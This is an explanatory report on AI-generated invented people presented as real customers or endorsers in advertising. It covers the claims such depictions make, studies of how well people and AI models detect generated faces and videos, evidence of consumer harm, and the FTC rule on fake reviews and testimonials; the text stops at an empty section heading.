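# When AI models should generate realistic invented people who are presented as real

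## What does it mean to present an invented person as real?

Someone presents an invented person as real when an ordinary viewer would believe that the person exists, had the experience described, or speaks for themselves. Generative AI models can depict a person who does not exist in what looks like an ordinary photograph or phone video, and can add a name, a life story and an opinion of a product. Invented people also have many innocent uses, such as characters in novels and placeholder customer faces in design drafts.

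Invented people were being sold online before today's AI models existed. *GenAI Against Humanity* (2023) describes a website that sold a "unique, worry-free" fake person for $2.99, or a thousand for $1,000, when spies, propagandists and online harassers were already using such faces to hide their identities. Juul (2026), in *Ulovligt på flere niveauer*, an investigation for the Danish fact-checking outlet TjekDet, later found legitimate Danish companies advertising with generated people and made-up customer stories. Denmark's consumer council reviewed three examples and judged them all misleading. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, found TikTok posts that used crying AI-generated women to promote "wellness" services and apps for people on weight-loss drugs.

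### One picture, five uses

An AI model generates a picture of a woman in her early forties holding a jar of skin cream. The woman does not exist, and what viewers believe about her depends on where the picture appears.

A publisher might put a generated photo of an invented person on the cover of a novel. Readers know that the characters are fictional, and if some assume that a real person posed for the photo, the mistake doesn't affect them.

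A design studio might put the same picture in a draft of the cream-maker's website, with "Maria, 42" and two lines about her eczema underneath as filler text. Only the designer and the client see the draft, and both know that Maria is a placeholder.

The cream-maker might then run the picture in an advert, with no name and no words attributed to the woman. Guess ran a similar advert in the August 2025 print edition of *Vogue*, with a generated model and a disclosure in small print (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI influencer*). Most viewers will assume that a hired model posed, which is false but seldom affects what they buy. However, the woman's skin can mislead them about the cream itself. *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026), a guide by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes mascara cases in which the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulator, held that consumers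 took a model's lashes as evidence of what the mascara could do. A shopper who credits the cream for the woman's clear skin has likewise formed a false belief, even if the advert makes no written claim.

Now the cream-maker adds the caption "Maria, 42" and a quotation in which she says her eczema cleared in three weeks. The advert has become a testimonial, an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The reader now believes that a particular woman had eczema. In MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), a vice-president of the NAD objects that a generated character has never tried the product, so it has no benefits to report.

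Finally, somebody opens a social media account in Maria's name and posts about her kitchen, her dog, her flare-ups and, occasionally, the cream. Marketers call a generated character with its own account an AI influencer. The account is also a sock puppet if its operator uses the false identity to pass as an independent person. The OECD's *Brands Use Undisclosed AI-Generated Influencers in Social Media Marketing* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, records British brands promoting products this way without disclosing it, while non-disclosure agreements stop the content creators from talking about it.

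Between them, these uses involve three different claims: that Maria exists, that she had the experience, and that she speaks independently of the seller.

| Use of the picture | She exists | She had the experience | She speaks independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel cover | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Layout mock-up | Not claimed, since the client knows | Not claimed | Not claimed |
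| Unnamed figure in an advert | Weakly implied | Sometimes implied, by her skin | Not claimed |
| Advert captioned "Maria, 42" | Claimed | Claimed | Partly: the seller plainly bought the space, but the opinion appears to be hers |
| Account in Maria's name | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed, with no seller in view |

These claims should be considered separately, because each can be false while the others are true or absent. Real people can make a false claim of experience. Loeb & Loeb cite a settlement in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, objected to media hosts who discussed their experience with a product they had never used. A customer whom the seller secretly pays exists and has used the product she praises, but she is not independent. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a firm called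 Movchan Agency that pitched stories to journalists through invented publicists. Publicists openly speak for clients and need not have tried what they promote, so the journalists were wrong mainly about whether the publicists existed. A clinic could also protect a real patient's privacy by putting a generated face beside the patient's words, so that the testimonial describes a true experience with a false face.

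A notice that a person is AI-generated therefore corrects one claim but can leave others uncorrected. Loeb & Loeb give the example of a video that looks like an ordinary TikTok post, with someone in a car talking into a phone about a product. Even with an AI notice in small type at the bottom, viewers may believe that a real consumer used the product. The firm would not be surprised if the FTC held that the notice did not correct that impression, though it knows of no case directly on point.

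The picture is identical in all five uses. Schneier (2007), in *Truth and Photographs*, quotes an essay in which the filmmaker Errol Morris argues that without context or a caption "a photograph is neither true nor false", and that truth belongs to the statements people make about it. *How to Do Things with Pictures* reports a similar view among analytic philosophers, that a picture with a label can work like a declarative sentence.

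But a caption is not always necessary. In *How pictures can lie* (2019), the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn discusses a 1997 front page of *The Mirror* with an edited photograph of Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed apparently about to kiss. In the unedited picture, Fayed was facing another way. Viebahn argues that the newspaper lied because it committed itself, by printing the picture, to the claim that the two had faced each other. On his account, someone lies by committing themselves to something they believe is false, while someone who merely misleads can still deny having claimed it.

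By that test, the cream-maker who runs the picture of the unnamed woman is at worst misleading, because it can say truthfully, if pedantically, that it never called her a customer. It loses that defence once it adds the caption "Maria, 42". The same caption in a mock-up makes no claim, because the client knows it is filler. Presentation therefore includes the words, the place of publication and what the audience already knows. A mock-up can become a false testimonial if someone puts it online unchanged.

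### Invented people and deepfakes

Public discussion tends to call all of this "deepfakes". In the ordinary sense, described in *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026), a deepfake shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said, though EU law words its definition differently. Maria's picture is not a deepfake in this sense because it doesn't show a real person. Academic work has mostly studied deepfakes of real people. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 peer-reviewed papers. They found that 95.3% covered the transfer of one identity onto another and 5.9% covered wholly artificial identities; a paper could count under both.

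Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) offer a more useful scheme in *Generative AI Misuse*, which analysed about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They ask whether a generated figure is a real person or entirely synthetic, whether it is static or interacts in real time, and how someone is using it. Taking a real person's identity and acting on their behalf is "impersonation", and a still image of a real person somewhere they have never been is "appropriated likeness". Creating a synthetic persona and making it act in the world is "sockpuppeting", which describes Maria's account well. Putting Maria on the cover of a novel is not misuse, but we can only tell that by asking how she is being used.

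The distinction matters because the usual remedies for deepfakes depend on the person in the picture. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) starts from the concern that a likeness may be used outside its subject's control or consent. Publicity rights, which let people control the commercial use of their name and face, also need someone to hold them. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes how the likenesses of several academics, including Professor Taylor-Robinson, appeared in fake videos promoting supplements. After he and his children complained, TikTok agreed that the videos broke its rules and restricted their reach, though at that stage it left them up. Nobody can make the same complaint about Maria, because her face belongs to no one. Automated defences have the same gap, since Meta matches faces in suspect adverts against a roster of public figures, now more than 500,000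 according to Rijo, that does not include Maria.

A company can have a person's consent to use their likeness and still deceive its customers. The clothing chain H&M said in March 2025 that 30 models had agreed to let it create AI "digital twins" of them. A skincare firm with the same agreement would have treated the model fairly, but it would still be deceiving customers if it had her twin describe eczema she never had.

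Some generated figures fall between an invented person and a copy of a real one. *Recipe Scammers Are Using an AI-Generated Emily Blunt as a Slop Puppet* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes fake chefs and home cooks, one of them a copy of the actress. An operator may give such a figure a new name and call her invented, but if viewers recognise Emily Blunt, Blunt can object to the use of her likeness, and viewers can object to being shown a fake cook as real. New York's advertising law also draws the line at recognition. Its term "synthetic performer" covers a generated figure who appears human but is not recognisable as any real person.

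### Making Maria

An operator types a description of the woman, the room and the light, and an image model returns a picture. The examples in Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the documentation for its image models, are a sentence or two of plain English. To get the same face again, the operator supplies that picture as a reference image and asks for "the same woman" somewhere else. Runware's *Nano Banana 2*, a guide for customers who use Google's model through Runware, treats this as an ordinary request with a reference image added. Other tools can make her talk. HeyGen, which sells video avatars, will build one from a text prompt and store it as a named character (its documentation suggests "Sarah") with as many outfits and poses as the customer wants. It requires consent only for "digital twins" made from video footage. To add the jar, HeyGen's *Prompt like a pro* tells users to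 upload a photo of the product and ask for the avatar to hold it "with both hands, smiling slightly". A written description also produces the voice. In the tool described in Adobe's *Generate videos with virtual avatars*, the user picks a figure and types what it should say. The biography is the easiest part. In Rijo's account, an AI influencer starts as a written brief with a name, an age, a city and a backstory, and a language model may draft the captions and the replies to followers' messages.

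### Who can see what

Five parties stand along the route from the first prompt to a shopper reading about Maria's eczema, and each knows something different.

The model's developer can see the prompt, any reference images and the resulting picture, but usually not where the picture is published. It often can't tell from the request how the picture will be used. A publisher, a design studio and a cream-maker could all type "a woman in her forties holding a jar of skin cream, soft bathroom light". Google warns users against generating images that deceive and puts a hidden watermark called SynthID in every picture, but it doesn't learn from either where the picture ended up. Sometimes the operator reveals more, for instance by asking a language model for a testimonial quotation from Maria about her eczema for a product page. Even then, a designer who wants realistic filler for a mock-up might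 make the same request in the same words.

A company that builds a product on the model often has better evidence of how a customer will use an invented person. HeyGen may have the photo of the jar as well as the avatar's name, and Adobe's tool needs the script before the figure can speak. A script in which the avatar describes using the cream for three weeks is fairly strong evidence of what the customer intends. The company has no comparable evidence when the customer downloads a picture and adds the caption in another program.

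The advertiser knows whether a customer called Maria exists, whether anybody's eczema cleared, and who is paying for the account. An outside agency or freelancer who makes the content may know only part of this.

The platform has the finished post, the account behind it and, for a paid advert, the advertiser's account, but it never had the prompt. Advertisers submit adverts through self-serve tools, and Rijo explains that platforms act against deepfake adverts afterwards, when they review an advert or an account. As of October 2026, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all asked the account's operator to switch on the AI label, so the decision was left to the party with the most to gain from leaving it off.

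The audience sees the face, the caption and any label others chose to attach. MediaPost mentions a *New York Times* video report from July 2026 that found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers recommending supplements to Americans. Someone who comes across one while scrolling can't see the prompt or the customer records, and has to judge mostly by how the person looks and sounds.

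## Can viewers tell, and what does the deception cost them?

In recent experiments that mix generated faces or videos with real ones, people correctly tell which are which about 43% to 85% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The range is wide because accuracy depends on which tool made the fakes, how carefully the researchers prepared them, and who was looking. Researchers know less about how much the deception harms viewers. The best estimate comes from a shopping experiment that used fake reviews and no generated faces.

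### Generated faces

Much of the later work starts from an experiment by Nightingale and Farid (2022). The generated faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces faces and a second tries to tell them from photographs. This competition makes the faces more realistic. According to *What you see is not what you get anymore*, a later study of how people perceive AI images, 315 untrained participants correctly sorted 48.2% of the faces as real or generated, about what guessing would give. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that people also rated the generated faces as more trustworthy than the real ones.

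Miller and colleagues (2023) found that people judged White generated faces to be human more often than they did actual human faces, and that the participants who made the most mistakes were also the most confident. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, describe the proposed explanation that GANs tend to produce faces close to the average, which viewers find familiar and therefore take for real.

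Both results are still widely quoted, but a picture like Maria's would now usually come from a different kind of model. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used faces from diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise. Participants judged real faces to be real more often than they did generated ones, so the study did not find Miller's effect.

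Two studies of ChatGPT's faces reached almost opposite results. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to invent a person to match each of 96 photographs in gender, ethnicity, background and lighting. They then adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of each generated picture to make it look more like the matching photograph. The 110 participants were right 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The study's statistical model estimates that they correctly identified 62% of the real photos but only 20% of the generated ones.

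In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) drew their real photos from the same public collection and generated counterparts with ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3. Their 1,664 participants averaged 85.2%.

How the pictures were prepared may explain much of the gap. Kim and Kim's participants often said they relied on texture and a painting-like look, and among those using phones, people who relied on these cues scored somewhat higher. Kramer's adjustments to blur and contrast could have hidden those signs. Kim and Kim also gave everyone four practice pictures with feedback, which Kramer did not. Neither study tested these explanations, but the first matters for advertising because an operator who wants Maria to pass for a customer can edit her picture too.

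Other results fall in between. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult Midjourney pictures and similar photographs, and 165 users got 54% right. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, 50,444 participants recognised 76% of generated pictures and 74% of real ones. Accuracy therefore depends on the pictures as much as on the people looking at them.

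The overall average also hides differences between viewers. In Kim and Kim's data, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age on phones, compared with 0.2 points on computers. People in their twenties averaged about 88% and people in their sixties about 66%. A seller of products for older people could therefore fool many more viewers than you would expect from the overall average.

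### Generated video

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 US adults in November 2025 on clips from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. Each person watched nine generated and nine real videos of everyday health, nature and entertainment scenes, all without sound, and on average judged 62.5% correctly. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar average of 60% among 87 people who judged 36 silent clips. Their participants recognised 79% of the generated clips animated from a still image, but only 43% of those Veo 3 made from a written description. Because each technique used a different model, the gap may reflect the models as well as the techniques. Neither study focused on faces or on people speaking to the camera, so both are indirect evidence about a video of Maria talking.

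The British consumer organisation Which? came closer to that case in March 2026. It showed 514 UK adults three videos each, drawn from a set of two real and two fake ones, and reported that 70% failed to identify all three correctly. If everyone had guessed, 87.5% would be expected to fail, so the participants did better than chance. Which? also reported that 8% got every video wrong and 21% got just one right. This leaves roughly 41% with two right and 30% with three, so about 64% of all judgements were correct, which is very close to Xue's result.

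Experts did not do reliably better. Which? sent eight fake videos to a deepfake detection team at Kingston University, whose tools marked only three as conclusively fake. A second expert, who had time to check three of the eight, concluded that all three were fake, although the Kingston team had identified them as real.

People's sense of their own detection skill is only sometimes accurate. Xue's participants predicted their average score almost perfectly, but they overestimated their rank relative to others by about 13 percentile points. Participants who were overconfident in individual answers were more willing to share the videos and more inclined to call them human-made. Kim and Kim, by contrast, found that people who rated themselves good at detection tended to score higher.

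Participants in all these experiments are told that some of what they see is fake and asked to look for it. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), which studies a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious media together, notes that earlier studies typically use fixed material and explicitly ask people to judge it. Shoppers get no such instruction, so the experiments probably overstate how often an ordinary viewer would notice a fake. But shoppers can also read the comments and look through the account's older posts, which would make fakes easier to spot.

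### The real people called fake

We need two numbers to judge a detector: the hit rate, which is the share of generated people it calls generated, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real people it calls generated. A viewer who called every testimonial fake would catch every invented customer, but would also call every real customer fake.

Psychologists combine these into a measure of sensitivity called d′:

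d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes zero. A d′ of zero means that the viewer is as likely to call a real person fake as an invented one. A negative value means that the viewer is more likely to call the real person fake. Kramer's participants averaged −0.50 and Xue's 0.66. A separate measure, the criterion, shows whether a viewer tends to answer "real" or "fake" overall.

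Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, show why accuracy matters on both generated and real portraits. They tested 19 AI models on the portraits from the earlier human study, in which people had recognised 84.7% of the generated portraits and 85.7% of the real ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught every generated portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the fakes but recognised only 31.8% of the real photos. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to miss a fake than to misjudge a real photo. Its reported scores work out at about 87% of the fakes caught and 98.5% of the real photos recognised.

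The consequences get worse when fakes are rare. Suppose a shopping site carries 1,000 testimonials with portraits, and 50 of the customers are invented. If the rates from this test held, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Who judges | Invented customers caught (of 50) | Real customers called fake (of 950) | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 42 | 136 | 24% |
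| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 216 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 648 | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 14 | 75% |

The people in this study were right 85% of the time, yet about three in four of their accusations would be against real customers. If half the testimonials were invented, about 86% of their accusations would be correct. Nobody knows the share on any given site, so viewers can't know how much to trust their suspicions. The models' figures are also less stable than they look, because changing the example pictures shown to the models beforehand altered at least one answer on about a quarter of the portraits.

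### Can people learn?

Training helps. Nightingale and Farid taught a second group of 219 people to look for the flaws that generators leave in faces, and accuracy rose to 59%. But part of the improvement from training can come from people becoming more suspicious of everyone.

Gray and colleagues tried a similar lesson, lasting about five minutes, on faces from a newer GAN. The lesson covered signs such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Across several experiments, they tested 381 people of ordinary ability and 283 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. In the main task, ordinary participants without the lesson caught 31% of the generated faces, while a separate group who had the lesson caught 51%.

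Despite this apparently large gain, the trained group's d′ was still about zero, up from −0.49 without training. Training had taken people from being systematically fooled to guessing. The reported averages imply that untrained participants called a little under half of the real faces fake, and trained participants about half. Training did have a practical benefit for super-recognisers, who went from chance to clearly above it and caught 64% of the fakes after training.

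*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* also notes early evidence that visual training helps people detect deepfakes but doesn't help them recognise real images. It tested a longer lesson, in which an expert spent 30 minutes taking US government analysts through seven real images and 50 generated ones.

The most promising result comes from a different kind of training, in which Dawel, George and colleagues directed people's attention to the overall impression a face makes (*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*). All 45 trainees improved on faces they had not trained on, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best trainees came close to perfect. The University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* lists the six qualities involved: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness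 and expressiveness. Untrained people often take symmetry and attractiveness as signs that a face is human, when in fact they suggest it is AI-generated.

But these were StyleGAN faces, and Dawel says the team still has to find out whether the training works on faces from other generators. Miller's explanation for GAN faces was that they look more average, but participants in the diffusion-model study found generated faces slightly more distinctive than real ones. Training on faces from one kind of generator could therefore mislead people about faces from another.

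### Three campaigns

*The Guardian* reported in June 2026 that brands were promoting products with AI-generated influencers. According to PYMNTS's summary of the report, *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026), companies made content that purported to show a real customer's experience without telling viewers that the customer was invented. CX Network's *Virtual influencers being used for customer acquisition* identifies the brands as Once, a photo app; Maket, an interior design app; and Ashle, a clothing retailer based in Dubai.

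Both the customers and their experience with the product were invented. How much that matters to a buyer depends on the product. Someone can try a photo app for a few minutes and find out whether it works. Clothes bought online are harder to check in advance, and a generated woman has never worn the dress, so her picture is poor evidence of how it fits.

The fiction is much more elaborate in the TikTok posts that Harrison Dupré described in October 2026. An account called WellWithHer showed a woman weeping in bed, who says in the caption that she hid her weight-loss injections from her sister for six months. The next image is a phone screen with a long, forgiving message from "Sis" and, below it, a reminder from an app called Enzo that it is time for her injection. In another post, a woman cries at her desk over a message from her daughter "Emma", who has found the medicine in the fridge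 and asks whether they can get tacos after practice.

The women, their relatives and the messages are all invented. The posts look like personal confessions, and the app's notification is the only sign of a product. They claim almost nothing about how well Enzo works, but a viewer may come away believing that women like her take these drugs in secret, feel better and find their families proud of them. A buyer who later finds that the app is good still won't discover that this was false. Harrison Dupré calls the first woman "obviously AI-generated", so some viewers will realize she is fake, though the detection studies suggest that many won't.

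The Danish adverts that Juul described in November 2026 ran on Facebook and featured invented customers recommending the companies' services. The companies responded that outside agencies had produced and sent out the adverts. The adverts differ from a scam because the service exists and may be good. The next section discusses whether such adverts are lawful.

### What buyers lose

None of these three reports measures what buyers lost. The strongest evidence on that is an experiment by Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*. They built a website resembling Amazon and asked a representative sample of about 10,000 people in the UK to choose one of five products at the same price. One product was the worst, one was the best and three were average. The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions of the site, some of which carried fake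 positive reviews of the worst product.

The fake reviews made people more likely to choose the product they promoted. This left buyers worse off by an estimated loss of about 12 cents for every dollar spent. A short lesson on fake reviews reduced that loss by 44%.

This is good evidence that invented customers can cost real customers money, since random assignment rules out the explanation that careless shoppers seek out badly reviewed shops. But the size of the loss is specific to that experiment, because the researchers attached the fake reviews to a product they knew to be inferior. The loss would be smaller if the product were nearly as good as its rivals. It could be much larger for a product that does nothing, or for a health product that somebody buys instead of getting treatment.

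It is also unclear how the result applies to generated faces and videos. A face might make a recommendation more persuasive, particularly if people find generated faces trustworthy, or it might arouse suspicion. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) reports that the best generated advertising images can match or beat human-made ones on measures such as click rates, if the brief and execution are good. Clicks show that a picture attracts attention, but they don't show that it misleads people into a bad purchase. The school also considers generated images far riskier for products that depend on trust.

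Official warnings tend to assume that deception leaves consumers worse off. For example, the Ohio Attorney General's *Beware of AI-generated customer reviews* (2025) warns consumers that they may end up with products that don't meet their expectations when reviews aren't based on real purchases. This is a sensible inference, but the warning doesn't measure the harm.

Buyers who get a decent product suffer a different kind of loss. The Danish firms' customers may have received exactly what they paid for, but they based their decision on a recommendation that nobody had made. If they had known, they might have asked more questions or compared more offers. This loss would be hard to measure in money, though many people would resent it.

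### What competitors and real customers lose

The shopping experiment suggests fairly directly that fake reviews take sales from honest competitors. The five products had the same price, and each person whom a fake review drew to the worst one would otherwise have chosen another. In a real market, other sellers would lose those sales. The size of that loss is an inference, because participants chose among products on an experimental site and no firm's revenue was at stake.

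Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* describes seven accounts that used different characters and life stories, some apparently AI-generated, to sell supposedly handmade goods. Their videos had hundreds of thousands of views. People who really make things by hand have to compete with these sellers for the same sympathetic buyers, and an invented craftsman costs almost nothing to produce. Similarly, a cream-maker that waits for real customers to report on their eczema competes with a rival that can generate fifty such reports in an afternoon.

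Real customers lose if people stop believing them. Detection studies measure part of this loss, because they record how often people mistake real images and videos for AI. People called about 14% of real portraits AI in Kim and colleagues' study and 38% of real photos in Kramer's. Sarfraz's participants wrongly labelled 36% of the real clips, and about half of the real nature footage. So a woman who posts a truthful video about her skin can expect some viewers to think she was generated, even when there are no fakes around it.

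These studies did not measure whether invented customers cause this distrust or whether the distrust changes what people buy. The experiments warned everyone to expect fakes, and the warning itself may have made people suspicious. Repeated exposure to invented customers could plausibly do the same outside the laboratory, but none of these studies followed viewers over time.

The victims sometimes include people whose photos are used to promote products they never recommended. Harrison Dupré's *This Sleazy GLP-1 Prescription Site Is Using Deepfaked "Before-and-After" Photos* describes how MEDVi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs, passed off photos of real people as photos of its own patients. When the patient is wholly invented, only buyers, competitors and real customers whose word is doubted can object, and each may find it hard to show what they lost.

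### Haven't adverts always used actors?

Advertisers have long hired models to pose with products and actors to play happy families, and viewers don't usually feel cheated. If that is acceptable, why would using an AI-generated person be worse?

Using a generated woman in the cream advert often doesn't mislead viewers about the product, because an unnamed hired model wouldn't have told them anything about the cream either. The exception is when her looks serve as evidence that the product works, as in the mascara cases. A real model could at least have used the cream before the shoot, but a generated one couldn't.

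The comparison with hired actors stops helping the advertiser once the ad adds "Maria, 42" and the story about eczema. If an actress spoke those lines and viewers took her for a customer, she would be a real person, but the claim that matters to a buyer, that the cream cleared her eczema, would be as false as it is for Maria. So hiring actors doesn't excuse the generated testimonial. Sellers could already deceive people in this way, and the deception was wrong for reasons that have little to do with AI.

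Actors are acceptable in many adverts because viewers recognise a performance. They know that the family at the breakfast table did not come forward to praise the cereal. An actor or a generated figure can also read out a real patient's words without misleading viewers who understand the arrangement. The section on labels discusses whether a notice is enough to make viewers understand it.

That understanding is weakest on social media, where the invented customers mostly appear. *Public want influencer ads to be clearly labelled, new research shows*, from the UK's Advertising Standards Authority, reports that many people struggle to tell when an influencer's content is advertising. Social media has no clear advertising breaks, and adverts often look like ordinary posts. A viewer who doesn't know she is watching an advert has no reason to suspect a script, so she also believes the speaker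 is independent. Human influencers cause this problem too, but they may actually have tried the product.

A seller can also produce false customers more easily with an image model than by hiring actresses. An actress costs money, knows what she has been asked to say, and can refuse or talk to a journalist afterwards. The operator of an image model can get another customer by changing a few words of the prompt. Each of these testimonials is no more false than one from an actress, but we should expect many more of them.

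## When is an invented reviewer or endorser illegal?

In the United States, a business breaks the law if it uses an invented reviewer or endorser to mislead buyers about whether that person exists or what they experienced with a product. The UK and the EU have similar bans, though they put more responsibility on the websites that publish reviews. In China, a regulator fined a company in November 2026 after its generated actress praised contact lenses she could not have worn. An advertiser in any of these places may still show a generated person if the advert does not mislead buyers about that person, subject to the labelling duties in the next section.

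### The American rule

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, already made fake testimonials illegal. But in 2021 the Supreme Court held, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency could not recover consumers' money through its usual route to court. The FTC (2024) then issued a rule specifically on reviews, explaining that a business that breaks such a rule can face civil penalties and that the agency can win refunds in one proceeding instead of two.

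The rule, part 465 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect on 21 October 2024. Section 465.2 covers fake and false reviews. Its text, which accompanies the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), applies to any "business", including a single person who sells products or services, so a freelancer who writes reviews for a living is a business. A customer who writes an honest review is not liable, even if somebody paid for the review.

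The rule treats reviews and testimonials differently. A consumer review is an evaluation on a website, or part of a website, set up to collect evaluations, such as the comments under a product in an online shop. A testimonial is a consumer testimonial if it appears to come from someone who has bought or used the product. If the cream-maker copies a review from the shop's page into an advert, the review becomes a testimonial. A comment on Reddit is normally neither, but it can become a testimonial if an advertiser paid for it.

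A review or testimonial violates section 465.2 if it "materially misrepresents, expressly or by implication" that the reviewer exists, that she used the product, or what her experience of it was. These correspond to the claims of existence and experience in the Maria example. The section does not list the claim that she is independent of the seller, but other parts of the rule partly address it by requiring company insiders to disclose their connection and by banning supposedly independent review sites that a seller controls.

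The word "materially" leaves room for some uses of generated people. The FTC's first draft would have banned all reviews by someone who "does not exist". Trade associations objected that this would also prohibit satirical reviews. The FTC accepted that the draft could catch speech that deceives nobody, gave virtual influencers as an example, and limited the whole section to material misrepresentations. In FTC law, a false impression is material if it is likely to affect what consumers do about a product. A business may therefore use an invented person, as long as it doesn't give buyers a false belief about that person that could influence the purchase.

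### Writing, buying and publishing

How much a business has to know before it is liable depends on what it did with the review.

| What the business does | Reviews | Testimonials | Must it have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes, creates or sells | Covered | Covered | No |
| Buys | Covered, if about itself or what it sells | Not mentioned separately | It knew or should have known |
| Publishes or spreads | Not covered if it merely hosts them | Covered, if about itself or what it sells | It knew or should have known |
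| Obtains from staff, agents or their close relatives for another website | Covered, if about itself or what it sells | Not covered here | It knew or should have known |

Paragraph (a) of the section covers writing, creating and selling. It applies to a cream maker that invents a customer for its own product and to an agency that does so for a client. In an FTC example, it would also apply to a business that hires one real consumer to write fifty reviews under different names. A later section of this report covers companies whose software writes the reviews and the FTC's case against one such tool, Rytr.

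Paragraphs (b) and (c) cover buying, publishing and obtaining reviews from insiders, and paragraph (d) limits both. A shop that merely hosts customers' reviews is not liable for the fake ones, even if it invites reviews and averages the star ratings. A seller may also ask all its past customers for reviews without having to investigate the reviews it receives, but it loses that protection if it asks only the customers it expects to be happy. A testimonial on the seller's own website never counts as hosting, because the seller chose to advertise with it.

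A magazine that prints the cream advert is also outside paragraph (b), since the testimonial isn't about the magazine or anything it sells.

Many of the businesses that commented on the draft were worried by the phrase "should have known". The FTC replied that a business that buys reviews has no general duty to contact each reviewer, but can't ignore warning signs, such as reviews that arrive too soon after purchase, come in a sudden batch or mention the wrong product. A business that scripts a testimonial should have a reasonable basis for thinking the words are true of the person who speaks them. As an example, the FTC cites its allegation that Google had iHeartMedia radio presenters record testimonials for a smartphone from a standard script, but refused to provide the phone when they asked for it.

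This standard makes it hard for an advertiser to blame its agency. Suppose the cream-maker writes the line about eczema and the agency generates Maria to go with it. The agency has created a fake testimonial, and the cream-maker has published it with no basis for believing the line was true of anybody. If the agency supplied both Maria and the story, the cream-maker could say it trusted the agency, but it would have had an obvious reason to ask questions if the agency produced customer stories without ever asking for a customer's name.

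The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation. Agencies normally raise such limits each year for inflation, but the White House budget office's memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* kept the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left the price data incomplete. To win a penalty, the FTC must also show that the business knew, or that the circumstances fairly implied it knew, that its conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. Courts decide how to count violations and may set much lower penalties. If a court counted each review separately, the cream-maker could owe up to about $2.65 million for fifty invented customers.

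### Maria under the rule

The advert that shows Maria's picture with the caption "Maria, 42" and her story about eczema is a clear violation. The cream-maker is a business, the advert is a testimonial, and readers will falsely believe that a woman called Maria exists, used the cream and got better. Her eczema story would persuade someone to buy the cream.

If the cream-maker removes the name and the quotation, most readers will assume the woman is a hired model. The picture is then usually no longer a testimonial, so section 465.2 doesn't apply.

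A quotation matters more than a name in making an advert a testimonial. An unnamed woman beside the words "My eczema cleared in three weeks" still looks like a customer, so the advert is still a testimonial. An advert that names her "Maria, 42" but doesn't quote her is harder to judge, because readers will think Maria exists but may not take her for a customer, and the FTC has given no example that settles the question.

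The picture alone can also be a testimonial, because the rule's definition includes demonstrations and likenesses as well as words. A "before" picture of the woman with inflamed skin and an "after" picture with clear skin would convey her experience with the cream even without a caption. Even if a single picture falls outside the rule, section 5 requires the cream-maker to have evidence for any claim about the cream that her skin's appearance implies.

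| Version | Is it a testimonial? | False impression | Likely result under section 465.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria, 42" with the eczema story | Yes | She exists, used the cream and recovered | Violation |
| Eczema story beside an unnamed woman | Yes | The same | Violation |
| "Maria, 42" with no story | Unclear | She exists and may be a customer | Depends on how readers take it |
| Picture alone | Usually not | Usually none about a customer | Outside the section |
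| Generated face beside a real customer's true words | Yes | The customer's appearance | No violation |
| Account in Maria's name that praises the cream | Yes | She exists, used the cream and recovered | Violation |

The TikTok posts for the app Enzo are a less obvious case because they make almost no claims about the app. But the injection reminder presents the crying woman as a user, so if a business made the posts to promote the app, they would probably count as testimonials from a user who doesn't exist. It is more debatable whether her story is material, but an advertiser that builds a post around a confession presumably expects it to affect viewers.

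### Actors and the Endorsement Guides

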